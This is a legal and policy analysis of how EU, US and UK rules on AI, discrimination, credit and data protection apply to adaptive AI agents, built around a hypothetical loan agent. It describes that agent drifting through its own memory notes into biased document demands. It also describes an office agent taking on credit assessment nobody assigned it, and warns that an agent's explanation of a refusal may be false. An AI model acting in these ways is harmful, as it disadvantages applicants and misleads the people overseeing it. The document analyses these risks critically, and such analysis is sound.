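The idea of a substantial change comes from EU product safety law. According to CERRE's summary of the Commission's guide to that law, the rule of thumb is that a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the risk beyond what the original assessment covered, so that the product needs new protective measures. Providers do not have to repeat tests on parts of the product that the change did not affect.

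Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the results must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

Suppose the bank documents that it will retrain its credit model every quarter on the same kinds of data, keep the ratio between any two groups' approval rates above 0.85, and restore the old model if the ratio falls below that. The documentation covers retraining that moves the ratio from 0.92 to 0.89, but not retraining that moves it to 0.81, because that is below the documented limit, even though the bank planned to retrain.

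The Act sets no numerical limit for unfairness, so the bank chose 0.85 itself and could have chosen 0.70. CERRE points out that providers can decide strategically how broadly to define the scope of their first assessment, because a broader scope leaves fewer later changes that require a new assessment. A plan containing only "the agent will learn from experience" would determine nothing in advance and should not qualify. But with self-assessment, no outsider has to read the plan before launch, whereas US regulators review comparable plans for medical devices.

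Small changes can also add up. If the ratio starts at 0.95 and each update lowers it by 0.02, it reaches 0.79 after eight updates, though no single update looks substantial. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office could require periodic reviews of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. CERRE also warns against a definition so broad that providers stop improving their systems. A review can address both concerns if it compares the current system with the one that passed the assessment, rather than with the previous version.

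### Adaptation, learning and drift in the loan agent

Nannini and colleagues see the boundary between anticipated adaptive behaviour and substantial modification as a particular challenge for agents. How the loan agent changed determines which side of that boundary it falls on.

The Act's duties are easiest to apply to anticipated adaptation. The agent asked the plumber for tax returns because the plumber's income varied, as the bank designed it to do. The system did not change, so there is nothing to reassess. The bank still needs to have tested the agent on people with irregular incomes, because it cannot claim to have anticipated behaviour it never examined.

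Scheduled retraining fits the exception in Article 43(4) well, as the quarterly plan shows, but an agent's memory may not, because the Act does not define "continue to learn". Nannini and colleagues count memory as "adaptiveness", the word in the Act's definition of an AI system, but the clauses on feedback loops and advance changes use "continue to learn" instead. If memory doesn't count as learning, the bank has no specific duty to control feedback loops that run through the agent's notes. It is more sensible to count memory as learning, because a biased note affects later applicants in much the same way as a biased training record, and excluding it would defeat the purpose of Article 15(4).

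The bank would then have to determine the effects of memory in advance. It can't predict what notes the agent will write, but it can limit their effects. For example, it could bar notes about groups of applicants, delete every note after 30 days, and cap the number of documents the agent may request. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the language model for cybersecurity reasons, but the recommendation applies here too. If separate software rejects any interest rate outside an approved range, that limit holds whatever the agent has learned.

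The Act's duties fit unplanned drift worst. Suppose the agent's notes about drop-outs lead it to demand tax returns from every self-employed applicant, and this disadvantages one ethnic group. The change appears to be a substantial modification, because the bank did not plan it and it affects compliance. The bank would then have to carry out a new assessment, although nobody there decided to change the agent and perhaps nobody knows that it has changed.

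A bank might reply that it did foresee the drift, because it warned in its documentation that memory could affect requests for documents. Article 3(23) partly supports this reply, since a provider can foresee that something will change without knowing how. Article 43(4) is stricter because it requires the provider to have determined the change in advance. If a vague warning were enough under Article 3(23), this stricter condition for systems that continue to learn would have little point.

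### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act. The duties described above support the following argument for that conclusion:

1. A provider must be able to demonstrate that its system meets the requirements, and must keep evaluating whether it still does.
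2. It must reassess the system after a substantial modification, so it has to be able to tell when one has happened.
3. If it cannot trace how the agent's behaviour has changed, it cannot tell whether the agent in use still matches the one it assessed.
4. It therefore cannot demonstrate compliance, even if the agent happens to be treating everyone fairly.

The third step is the weak point because a provider may be able to measure a change without being able to explain it. Suppose a vendor replaces the language model behind the loan agent without telling the bank. The bank cannot see what changed inside the model, but every week it can run the same 5,000 invented applications through the agent and compare the results for each group. If the results stay within the documented limits, the bank has good evidence that the agent still complies. The Act does not ban the use of static language models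 in lending, even though nobody can fully explain their inner workings either.

Testing the agent on a fixed set of invented applications can miss problems that arise only with real people, such as applicants getting tired of sending documents and giving up. If the results go outside the limits, the bank has to correct the agent. Without knowing the cause, it can do little except return to an earlier version, which is possible only if it saved one and the vendor still offers the old model.

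A provider could also argue that several of the requirements are matters of degree. Article 15 requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to reduce the risk from feedback loops "as far as possible". That wording may allow some drift. But a provider that doesn't know how much its system has drifted can't rely on this argument, because it cannot show that it has reduced the risk at all.

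The conclusion is right about agents whose changes nobody records or regularly tests, but it is too strong if "untraceable" includes every change whose cause is unknown. A bank can avoid the problem by saving dated copies of the agent's memory, recording model versions and having staff approve new notes, so the conclusion applies to a way of building agents more than to agents in general. The word "currently" could also mislead, because no credit or hiring agent has to meet these requirements before December 2027 and today's agents are therefore not breaking them.

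### A recruitment tool with new data or new weights

CERRE's examples show that the definition of substantial modification is hard to apply even to deliberate changes. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. This is probably a substantial modification, because the original assessment did not cover the new purpose, the new kinds of data or the new function.

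CERRE then makes the case less clear by changing one thing at a time:

- The retailer uses the system for all its jobs, not just entry-level ones.
- It regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance across demographic groups.
- It changes the weights in the scoring formula and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings supplied by the vendor.
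- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, which significantly affects accuracy.

CERRE does not settle these variants, because the answer depends on which changes the original assessment covered. Retraining is the most likely to qualify as a change determined in advance, but its safety depends on the limits set for it. Because of selective feedback, twelve more months of data on the people the retailer hired will not correct the model's mistakes about those it rejected.

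The settings deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Suppose two groups' scores are normally distributed with means of 60 and 55, each with a standard deviation of 10. With a cut-off of 65, the system shortlists 31% of one group and 16% of the other, a ratio of 0.51. With a cut-off of 45, it shortlists 93% and 84%, a ratio of 0.90. Only the second ratio meets the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, although the code, data and weights are identical in both cases.

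The retailer's lower cut-off would reduce the disparity, but the same control would let the retailer raise the cut-off next year. A vendor could argue that it foresaw any setting its software allows, but that defence should succeed only if it tested the whole range and documented the results. If it tested only a cut-off of 45, it foresaw that the retailer might change the cut-off but not how the change would affect applicants.

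### Hospital systems that depend on one another

In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and sounds an alarm sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's results to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

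The vendor of system A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor described this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C were validated on the old estimates. Suppose the update lowers a 78-year-old patient's estimated risk from 12% to 8%, and C treats anyone above 10% as high-risk. The patient's vital signs will now have to be worse before C alerts a nurse, although C has not changed and the patient is no healthier.

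The better estimate could therefore make the patient less safe, and no provider has clearly made a substantial modification. CERRE asks how the definition should apply when the risk comes from the interaction between systems. One answer would be to assess the whole chain as a single system, but the vendors sell their products separately and the hospital connected them. Post-market monitoring is more practical, since it should include interactions with other AI systems. But monitoring will usually detect the problem only after some patients have been affected, unless A's vendor warns the other vendors before the update.

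The loan agent can have the same problem inside a single bank. If a retrained fraud check starts giving lower risk scores, a credit model that uses those scores may approve different people. Here the bank controls every component, so it can assess them all together.

### A general assistant that ends up screening applicants

A system can also become high-risk because people use it differently. If a company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose chat system, it gives that system a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE contrasts this with a company that licenses the same chat system as an assistant for all its staff. Human resources employees first ask it to summarise CVs. Later, some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees, though they still rank the candidates themselves.

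A company might buy a general-purpose assistant that is not high-risk at the time, so no earlier assessment exists to compare later uses with. If staff then use it to compare job applicants, it could influence who gets an interview even though nobody decided to introduce a recruitment system. CERRE worries that a low threshold for treating uses as high-risk would turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers with the full set of duties. Its example is university teachers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand. But a high threshold would let a company avoid the rules by leaving the final decision to a person who always follows the assistant's comparison. A reasonable test would be how often the assistant's output changes the result.

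An agent may also enter a high-risk area by itself. For example, a bank manager might tell a general office agent to clear a backlog of loan enquiries. The agent reads the attached bank statements, decides which applicants look most reliable and books their appointments first. It is now assessing creditworthiness, although neither its provider nor the bank intended it to. CERRE concludes that the relevant clause, Article 25(1)(c), is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, and calls for guidance on who would be responsible.

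The Act's definitions can cover such an agent, as the Commission maintains, but its high-risk rules depend on what people intend a system to do. To narrow this gap, Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. With such an inventory, the bank would have seen that its office agent could open loan enquiries, and the bank could then have removed that access.

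### Unfinished standards and guidelines

Much of the uncertainty could disappear once the technical standards are ready. These harmonised standards, written at the Commission's request, turn the Act's requirements into detailed specifications, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing them and planned to finish in the last quarter of 2026. To speed up six of the most delayed drafts, they planned to publish them directly after a successful vote at the public enquiry stage, when outsiders can comment.

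For the loan agent, the most important draft is prEN 18283, on managing bias. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft and had not reached public enquiry. Only the quality management standard had completed that stage. The bias standard could settle questions the Act leaves open, such as which fairness measure a lender should use and how often it should test. To be useful for agents, it would also have to cover bias that a system acquires after release. However, Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a non-profit, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

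The AI Office is also writing guidelines on substantial modification, which were still to come when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. CERRE wants them to include lists of changes that do and don't count, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. It also proposes sorting changes by where they occur:

- in the model, for example through training on different data
- in the wider system, through new tools, data sources or instructions
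- in the safeguards, such as filters and safety thresholds
- in the organisation, such as who oversees the system.

These categories would help with most of the recruitment examples. They don't clearly cover notes that an agent writes for itself, which change its behaviour without anyone retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. The guidelines should specify whether such notes count as a change to the system.

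The Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The amendment removed the Commission's power to make a template binding, so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organisations. If the Commission publishes the guidance on that date, a bank will have three months to adapt its plan before the duties begin.

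## How do discrimination, credit and data protection law apply to an adaptive agent?

A law can regulate an adaptive agent's results or the procedure its owner follows. A ban on disparate impact regulates results, so an employer is liable if its recruitment agent rejects far more women than men without good reason, whether the cause was the original design, a retrained model or a note the agent wrote last week. An employer can meet a procedural requirement, such as a yearly bias audit, by having the tool audited on time, but the audit describes the tool only as it was in the period the data cover.

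Duties on results therefore suit adaptive agents better in principle, but US federal agencies have spent the past two years withdrawing from them. Where these duties remain, a claimant still has to prove what the agent did.

### A disparate impact claim over hiring

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is the main US law against job discrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that it covers practices with a disparate impact, and Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991. Knappenberger (2026) outlines the steps in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a report for Courthouse News. Applicants must show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer can reply that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

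When an agent keeps changing, it is hard to say what its policy is. Suppose 24 men and 24 women apply to an employer each week, and its agent shortlists 12 of the men and 6 of the women. The women's selection rate is half the men's, but the difference is only 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Over thirteen such weeks, the difference is 6.5 standard errors, far above the threshold. But if the agent rewrote its notes every week, the employer could object that the applicants are combining results from thirteen different policies and cannot prove that any one of them is discriminatory.

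The applicants' best answer is that the policy is the decision to let this agent screen people, and that decision never changed. Title VII partly supports this, because it lets a court treat a decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. But Congress wrote that clause for processes with many parts, and it is unclear whether a court would extend it to one agent that has had many versions.

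The choice of period matters as much. An employer will want to average results over a good year, while applicants will want to use the worst quarter. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Supreme Court held that applicants can challenge each later use of a discriminatory test, not just the decision to adopt it. Someone rejected in October can therefore challenge October's decisions even if the employer introduced the agent two years earlier.

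Employers often defend a test with a study showing that its scores predict job performance. An adaptive agent is harder to defend this way because a study of it in March is weak evidence about how it works in October.

Every earlier version of the agent is also a possible alternative. If March's version found equally good candidates and shortlisted men and women at similar rates, the employer had already used a less discriminatory option. To prove this, the applicants need a saved copy of March's version or good records of its decisions. They also have to show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative, and an employer that never noticed the change could argue that it never refused.

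### The federal retreat

In April 2025, an executive order made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In June 2026, the Justice Department published a legal opinion on the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. According to the opinion, the guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it helps serve a valid business purpose. Applicants, by contrast, would have to show that the specific practice directly caused the disparity, and name an alternative that would work equally well for the employer.

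Those demands would be especially hard to meet against an adaptive agent. If its notes, its underlying model and the mix of applicants all changed in the same quarter, it may be impossible to tell which change caused the gap. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a reply by former leaders of the equal employment agencies. They argue that the Supreme Court has long enforced Title VII's disparate impact rules without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not bind courts and cannot repeal a statute.

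The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency scheduled the final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Other agencies that share the guidelines could keep using them, and courts could still use the four-fifths rule as a rough measure. But employers would lose the EEOC's main instructions for checking their own tools.

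The retreat has gone furthest in credit:

| Area | Can people sue over effects alone? | Position of federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Yes, under Title VII | The Justice Department reads the law narrowly |
| Mortgages and housing | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | The housing department (HUD) proposes to delete its rules and leave the matter to courts |
| Personal loans, credit cards and most car loans | Disputed in court | The consumer finance regulator (CFPB) says the law does not allow it |
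| Federally funded programmes | No | The Justice and Education Departments have dropped it, and HUD proposes to |

The last row matters for agents in public services. As HUD (2026) explains in its proposal, the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private claimants can sue under the law on federally funded programmes only for intentional discrimination. Claims based on effects therefore depended on the agencies. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department now treats schools' policies as discriminatory only if they discriminate intentionally.

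### The effects test in credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in any part of a credit transaction. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test" with much the same steps as a hiring discrimination claim. Under this test, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group was unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate impact.

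If the bank in the running example had lent in the United States, its agent's demand for two years of tax returns would have been an obvious target for a discrimination claim. A claimant would have shown that the demand fell mainly on one ethnic group and led many of its members to abandon their applications. The bank would have said that it needed to verify irregular incomes. The claimant might then have pointed out that the agent had previously asked for only six months of bank statements, and that its borrowers had repaid just as well.

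In April 2026, the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that ECOA, unlike Title VII, has no wording about the effects of a practice, and that the original rule relied only on congressional committee reports. It also says the test might lead lenders to take race into account or deter them from innovating. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and many warned that the test matters more as lenders use complex AI. The consumer law organisation NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the new rule discards 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. One strong piece of evidence for the opponents is a 1976 Senate report, which said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

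The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Fair-housing groups and two firms had already sued to overturn it, but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), written arguments run until 12 January 2027 and the losing side will probably appeal. Even if the challengers win, the ruling might not help people refused loans before it, because ECOA protects lenders that followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

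Regulation B now covers neutral criteria only when they are proxies for a protected characteristic "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disadvantaging people. It therefore matters whether an agent learns to use a protected characteristic directly or a neutral criterion. If the loan agent wrote a note that applicants of a certain national origin tend to default, and charged them more because of it, the bank would be treating people differently on a prohibited ground, which is unlawful with or without an effects test. If the note concerned self-employed people or a postcode, and happened to affect mostly one group, nobody would have intended to disadvantage that group. The bank's position might change once staff saw the disparity and chose to keep the note, but if nobody reads the agent's notes, a claimant would have little evidence of intent.

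According to the CFPB's official commentary, credit scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, but unequal treatment could arise when a lender combines a score with individual discretion. An agent that chooses which applicants to ask for more documents brings that discretion back and applies it to far more people than one loan officer could.

Other laws fill part of the gap. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act still covers many home loans and that state laws against disparate impact are unaffected. The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover the bank's personal loans, so an American borrower's rights would depend heavily on where they lived. Federal supervision is also weaker. Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* describes three other financial regulators changing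 how they supervise fair lending after the 2025 order, and Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in supervision before the new rule took effect.

### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the clearest example of a duty to test at fixed intervals. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

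The auditor calculates the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although someone might then use the figure to help bring a claim under Title VII.

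An audit based on the median score can miss the effect of the cutoff an employer uses. In the retailer example, two groups had average scores of 60 and 55. If the groups are the same size, about 60% of the first group and 40% of the second score above the median, a ratio of 0.67. The audit would show 0.67 whether the retailer shortlisted everyone above 45, where the ratio of shortlisting rates was 0.90, or only those above 65, where it was 0.51.

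A yearly figure can also conceal large changes in an adaptive agent. In this invented example, equal numbers of men and women apply every month:

| Period | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September | 50% | 48% | 0.96 |
| October to December | 50% | 24% | 0.48 |
| Whole year | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |

The yearly ratio passes the four-fifths rule, even though the agent selected women at less than half the rate of men for three months. Changes in opposite directions can even cancel out completely. If an agent selects 50% of men and 30% of women for six months, then 30% of men and 50% of women for the next six, the yearly ratio is 1. The Toma City models could produce this pattern, since the group they favoured for a job depended on chance. Audits can also go out of date. If the auditor finishes in January and the vendor replaces the underlying model in February,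 then for most of the year the published figures can describe a tool that is no longer in use.

Compliance appears to be poor even for static tools. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the rest broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

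Weekly audits would fix the timing but not the gaps in coverage, and frequent tests on small samples would produce more false alarms.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI act required organisations using high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and to assess a system's impact every year and within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". Drift is by definition unintentional, so it would not have triggered the 90-day assessment. Only the yearly assessment and the general duty of care would have covered it. Like the EU AI Act, the Colorado act made an exception for learning that the organisation had planned and documented in advance.

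Lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026. The state has since moved to replace it with a narrower law, due to take effect in January 2027, that relies on notice, explanation and human review of adverse decisions. Those duties apply to each decision, however often an agent changes, but they are less useful for detecting patterns across many decisions.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that state discrimination law covers automated decision systems, including their disparate impact. They require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, which preserves some of the records needed to prove that impact. They also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of testing, relevant to a claim.

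The state's privacy rules apply to technology that fully or substantially replaces human decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and lending. From January 2027, businesses must tell people about the technology in advance, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses must also review their risk assessments every three years and update them within 45 days of a material change. But the privacy law exempts data already covered by federal financial privacy law, which probably removes much of a bank's lending from these rules.

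### What is the true reason for a refusal?

The CFPB left unchanged another part of Regulation B, which requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered and include every principal one. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

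With a static score, the lender can compare the points an applicant lost on each factor. An agent may take twenty steps, and an early step can determine what happens in later ones. Suppose the loan agent is assessing a self-employed applicant. At step 2, it retrieves its note about drop-outs, which leads it to ask for two years of tax returns at step 5. The applicant sends only one year, so at step 12 the agent enters a low, cautious estimate of income into the credit model. The model's score falls below the cut-off, and the agent refuses the loan at step 20.

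The agent could write a fluent explanation, but as Reed and colleagues warned, it might be false. A better method is to restore the agent as it was that day, run the application again with one thing changed, and see whether the refusal disappears. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the bank would need many runs. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

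| What the bank changes | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 |
| Adds the second year of tax returns | 20 |
| Raises the applicant's income by 10% | 85 |
| Removes the note from the agent's memory | 15 |

The missing tax return made a large difference, so "unable to verify income" would be a true reason. Income mattered much less, so "insufficient income" would be misleading, even though the credit model received a low income estimate. The note mattered most, but the notice would probably omit it, because lenders must name the factors that counted against an applicant but don't have to explain how or why they counted. The applicant would receive an accurate reason but never learn that a salaried person would not have had to send the tax return.

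Changing one thing at a time can also fail. If two problems were each enough to cause a refusal, removing only one would not change the outcome, and the bank could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The bank would also have to test combinations of changes. It can run these tests only if it saved the agent's memory and model versions from that day.

The duty has two gaps that matter more for agents than for static scores. A lender may answer an incomplete application with a notice asking for the missing information, and it owes nothing further if the applicant does not reply in time. People who give up because of the agent's requests therefore never receive reasons. A lender also owes no statement of reasons to someone who accepts a counteroffer. An American borrower who asked for five years at 9% and accepted three years at 11% would have no right under this rule to learn why the agent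 changed the terms.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to individual decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of online credit is a standard example. Such decisions are allowed if necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

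If the loan agent issues offers and refusals by itself, Article 22 clearly applies. An officer's signature takes a decision outside the article only if the officer has real influence over it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only calculated a probability of repayment and that the lender made the decision.

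The same reasoning could apply to a group of agents. If one company's agent scores applicants and another company's agent almost always follows the score, the scoring agent may legally be making the decision. The judgment is less useful for challenging a request for tax returns, because a single request is probably too minor to count as a similarly significant decision, even if such requests cause many people in one group to give up on their applications.

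In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a general description of how the system works is enough. For an adaptive agent, "actually applied" should mean the version that made the decision about that person. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers similar rights to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing. A lender therefore cannot avoid these rights by adding a token human step.

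Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help the bank, since a person could assess a £12,000 loan. The AI Act amendment of July 2026 was a separate measure and did not change Article 22.

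Britain has already loosened its version. Since February 2026, organisations there can automate most decisions that significantly affect people, if they inform those people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. If the plumber lives in Britain, the bank can let its agent set the 11% rate alone, but must provide a person who can reconsider it. That person can correct one loan but, like an officer overseeing the agent, is unlikely to notice a pattern across many loans.

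### Bank guidance on model risk

Banking supervision might cover changes in an adaptive agent that discrimination and data protection law miss. From 2011, American bank regulators relied on SR 11-7, guidance under which banks were to validate their models, monitor them and review each one at least once a year. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

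The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* drops the yearly minimum and bases the timing of validation on factors such as how often and how much a model changes. In principle, this suits adaptive systems much better. Under the guidance, banks should also consider interactions between models and monitor products they buy from vendors. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks' own risk management should determine the controls for those systems.

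Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers only part of the loan agent. It applies to the statistical model that estimates the chance of repayment, which the bank should check after retraining, but not to the language model that reads documents, writes notes and decides what to ask. A bank could therefore follow the guidance fully for the credit model while nobody checked the low estimates of income that the agent fed into it.

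Even within its scope, SR 26-2 offers applicants limited protection. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act on violations of law or unsafe practices. It also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and an agent that turns away creditworthy people from one group may cost the bank very little.

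American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. The regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), so the exclusion of agentic AI from the guidance may be temporary.

Under Regulation B, a lender whose credit scoring system uses an applicant's age must revalidate the system often enough to keep it statistically sound, but the regulation sets no fixed interval. The lender might check default rates for each band of scores, or whether recent applicants still resemble those used to validate the system. These checks can detect drift in accuracy, but not in fairness.

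### Is it enough to judge results?

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the Civil Rights Act sets the right test for any screening device, old or new: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows sees the act as one of the few tools available until Congress passes new laws, though not a complete answer to AI. In finance, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues similarly observe that institutions have important duties concerning their outcomes but apply their controls to individual components.

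For adaptive agents, this approach has an advantage over the EU AI Act's rules on substantial modification, because nobody has to decide whether an agent with a thousand new notes is a new system. An employer also cannot escape liability by stating in its paperwork beforehand that the agent would change, since that would not make the results fairer.

The opposing argument is that a right to fair results does little for people who cannot find out what the results were. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, but needs records of about 190 applicants from each group to show that a gap between approval rates of 50% and 40% is statistically significant. The employer or bank holds all of those records. A court can order it to hand them over, as rejected applicants are seeking in the litigation against the software vendor Workday, but usually only after a claimant has produced enough evidence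 to start a case. Even then, the court cannot order an employer to produce a version of the agent that no longer exists.

Public data are shrinking too. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop collecting the workforce data it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Those data covered employees, not applicants, so they could not have proved that a particular agent was biased, but investigators could use them to decide where to look.

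American consumer lenders often have no data on applicants' race or ethnicity, because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask for it on loans other than mortgages, except to test their own compliance. Lenders and researchers therefore estimate these characteristics from names and addresses. Some lenders asked the CFPB to clarify whether they may lawfully use such estimates to check compliance. A bank can avoid estimating by running invented applications through its agent. If it corrects the problems it finds, the rules may let it withhold the test results from claimants. This encourages banks to test but can hide evidence from the people affected.

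Borrowers have up to five years to sue under ECOA, but lenders generally have to keep the records of a consumer application for only 25 months. These records include written information used to evaluate the application, which should cover a note the agent retrieved. The rule does not clearly require the lender to keep the rest of the agent's memory or the model that read the note, and without them nobody can rerun the decision.

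The objection about evidence is the stronger one for adaptive agents, but it supports adding records to a duty on results rather than replacing that duty with more procedure. A procedure achieves little when it measures the wrong period and sets no limit, as New York's audit does. California's employment rules are closer to what is needed, but four years of data will help only if the data show which version of the agent made each decision. Better records alone would not be enough for American personal loans, because federal rules now treat an unjustified disparity as unlawful only if somebody intended it.

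## Who answers for an unfair decision by an agent?

A ban on unfair decisions does little for a rejected applicant unless somebody has to answer for breaking it. If a loan officer turns down a creditworthy plumber out of prejudice, the plumber can blame the officer who made the decision and the bank that employed the officer. Blame is harder to assign when an AI agent turns the plumber down because of a note it wrote for itself, since several organisations helped to build and run the agent but none of them chose the refusal.

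### The accountability gap

Reed and colleagues argue that it makes sense to hold people responsible for a harm only if, at the same time, they could have known about the risk and could have prevented it. An adaptive agent weakens both knowledge and control, because it revises its methods as it learns, and it acts without approval for each step. If no person or firm had enough of both, it seems unfair to blame any of them, even though someone suffered harm. The FCA's Mills Review warns of the same danger, a "potential gap" between the results of AI decisions and the regulator's ability to find a responsible party.

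The argument depends on what counts as knowing about a risk. The bank could have predicted that an agent with a memory would sometimes draw false conclusions from a few cases, because language models did so in the Toma City hiring game. This is true even though the bank could not have predicted that its agent would write a note about self-employed applicants dropping out. A restaurant that undercooks chicken can't predict which customer will fall ill, but that doesn't excuse it. Reed and colleagues accept that a firm may foresee general categories of risk even if it can't foresee particular actions.

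The same applies to control. The bank could not approve every request for documents in advance, but it decided whether the agent had a memory and how many documents it could demand. The gap is therefore narrower than the argument implies. It covers harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, and harms from interactions between parts made by different firms, when each firm understands only its own part.

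### Whoever delegates accepts the risk

A common reply is that the bank accepted the risk when it chose to delegate the decision to an agent. It could have kept its loan officers or used a static score, and it presumably chose the agent to save money. The applicant had no say in that choice. If the bank keeps the savings from using an agent, it should also compensate anyone the agent treats unfairly.

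Data protection authorities already take roughly the view that an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority then recovered debts from them in ways that did serious long-term damage. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because the authority had deployed the system and used its output.

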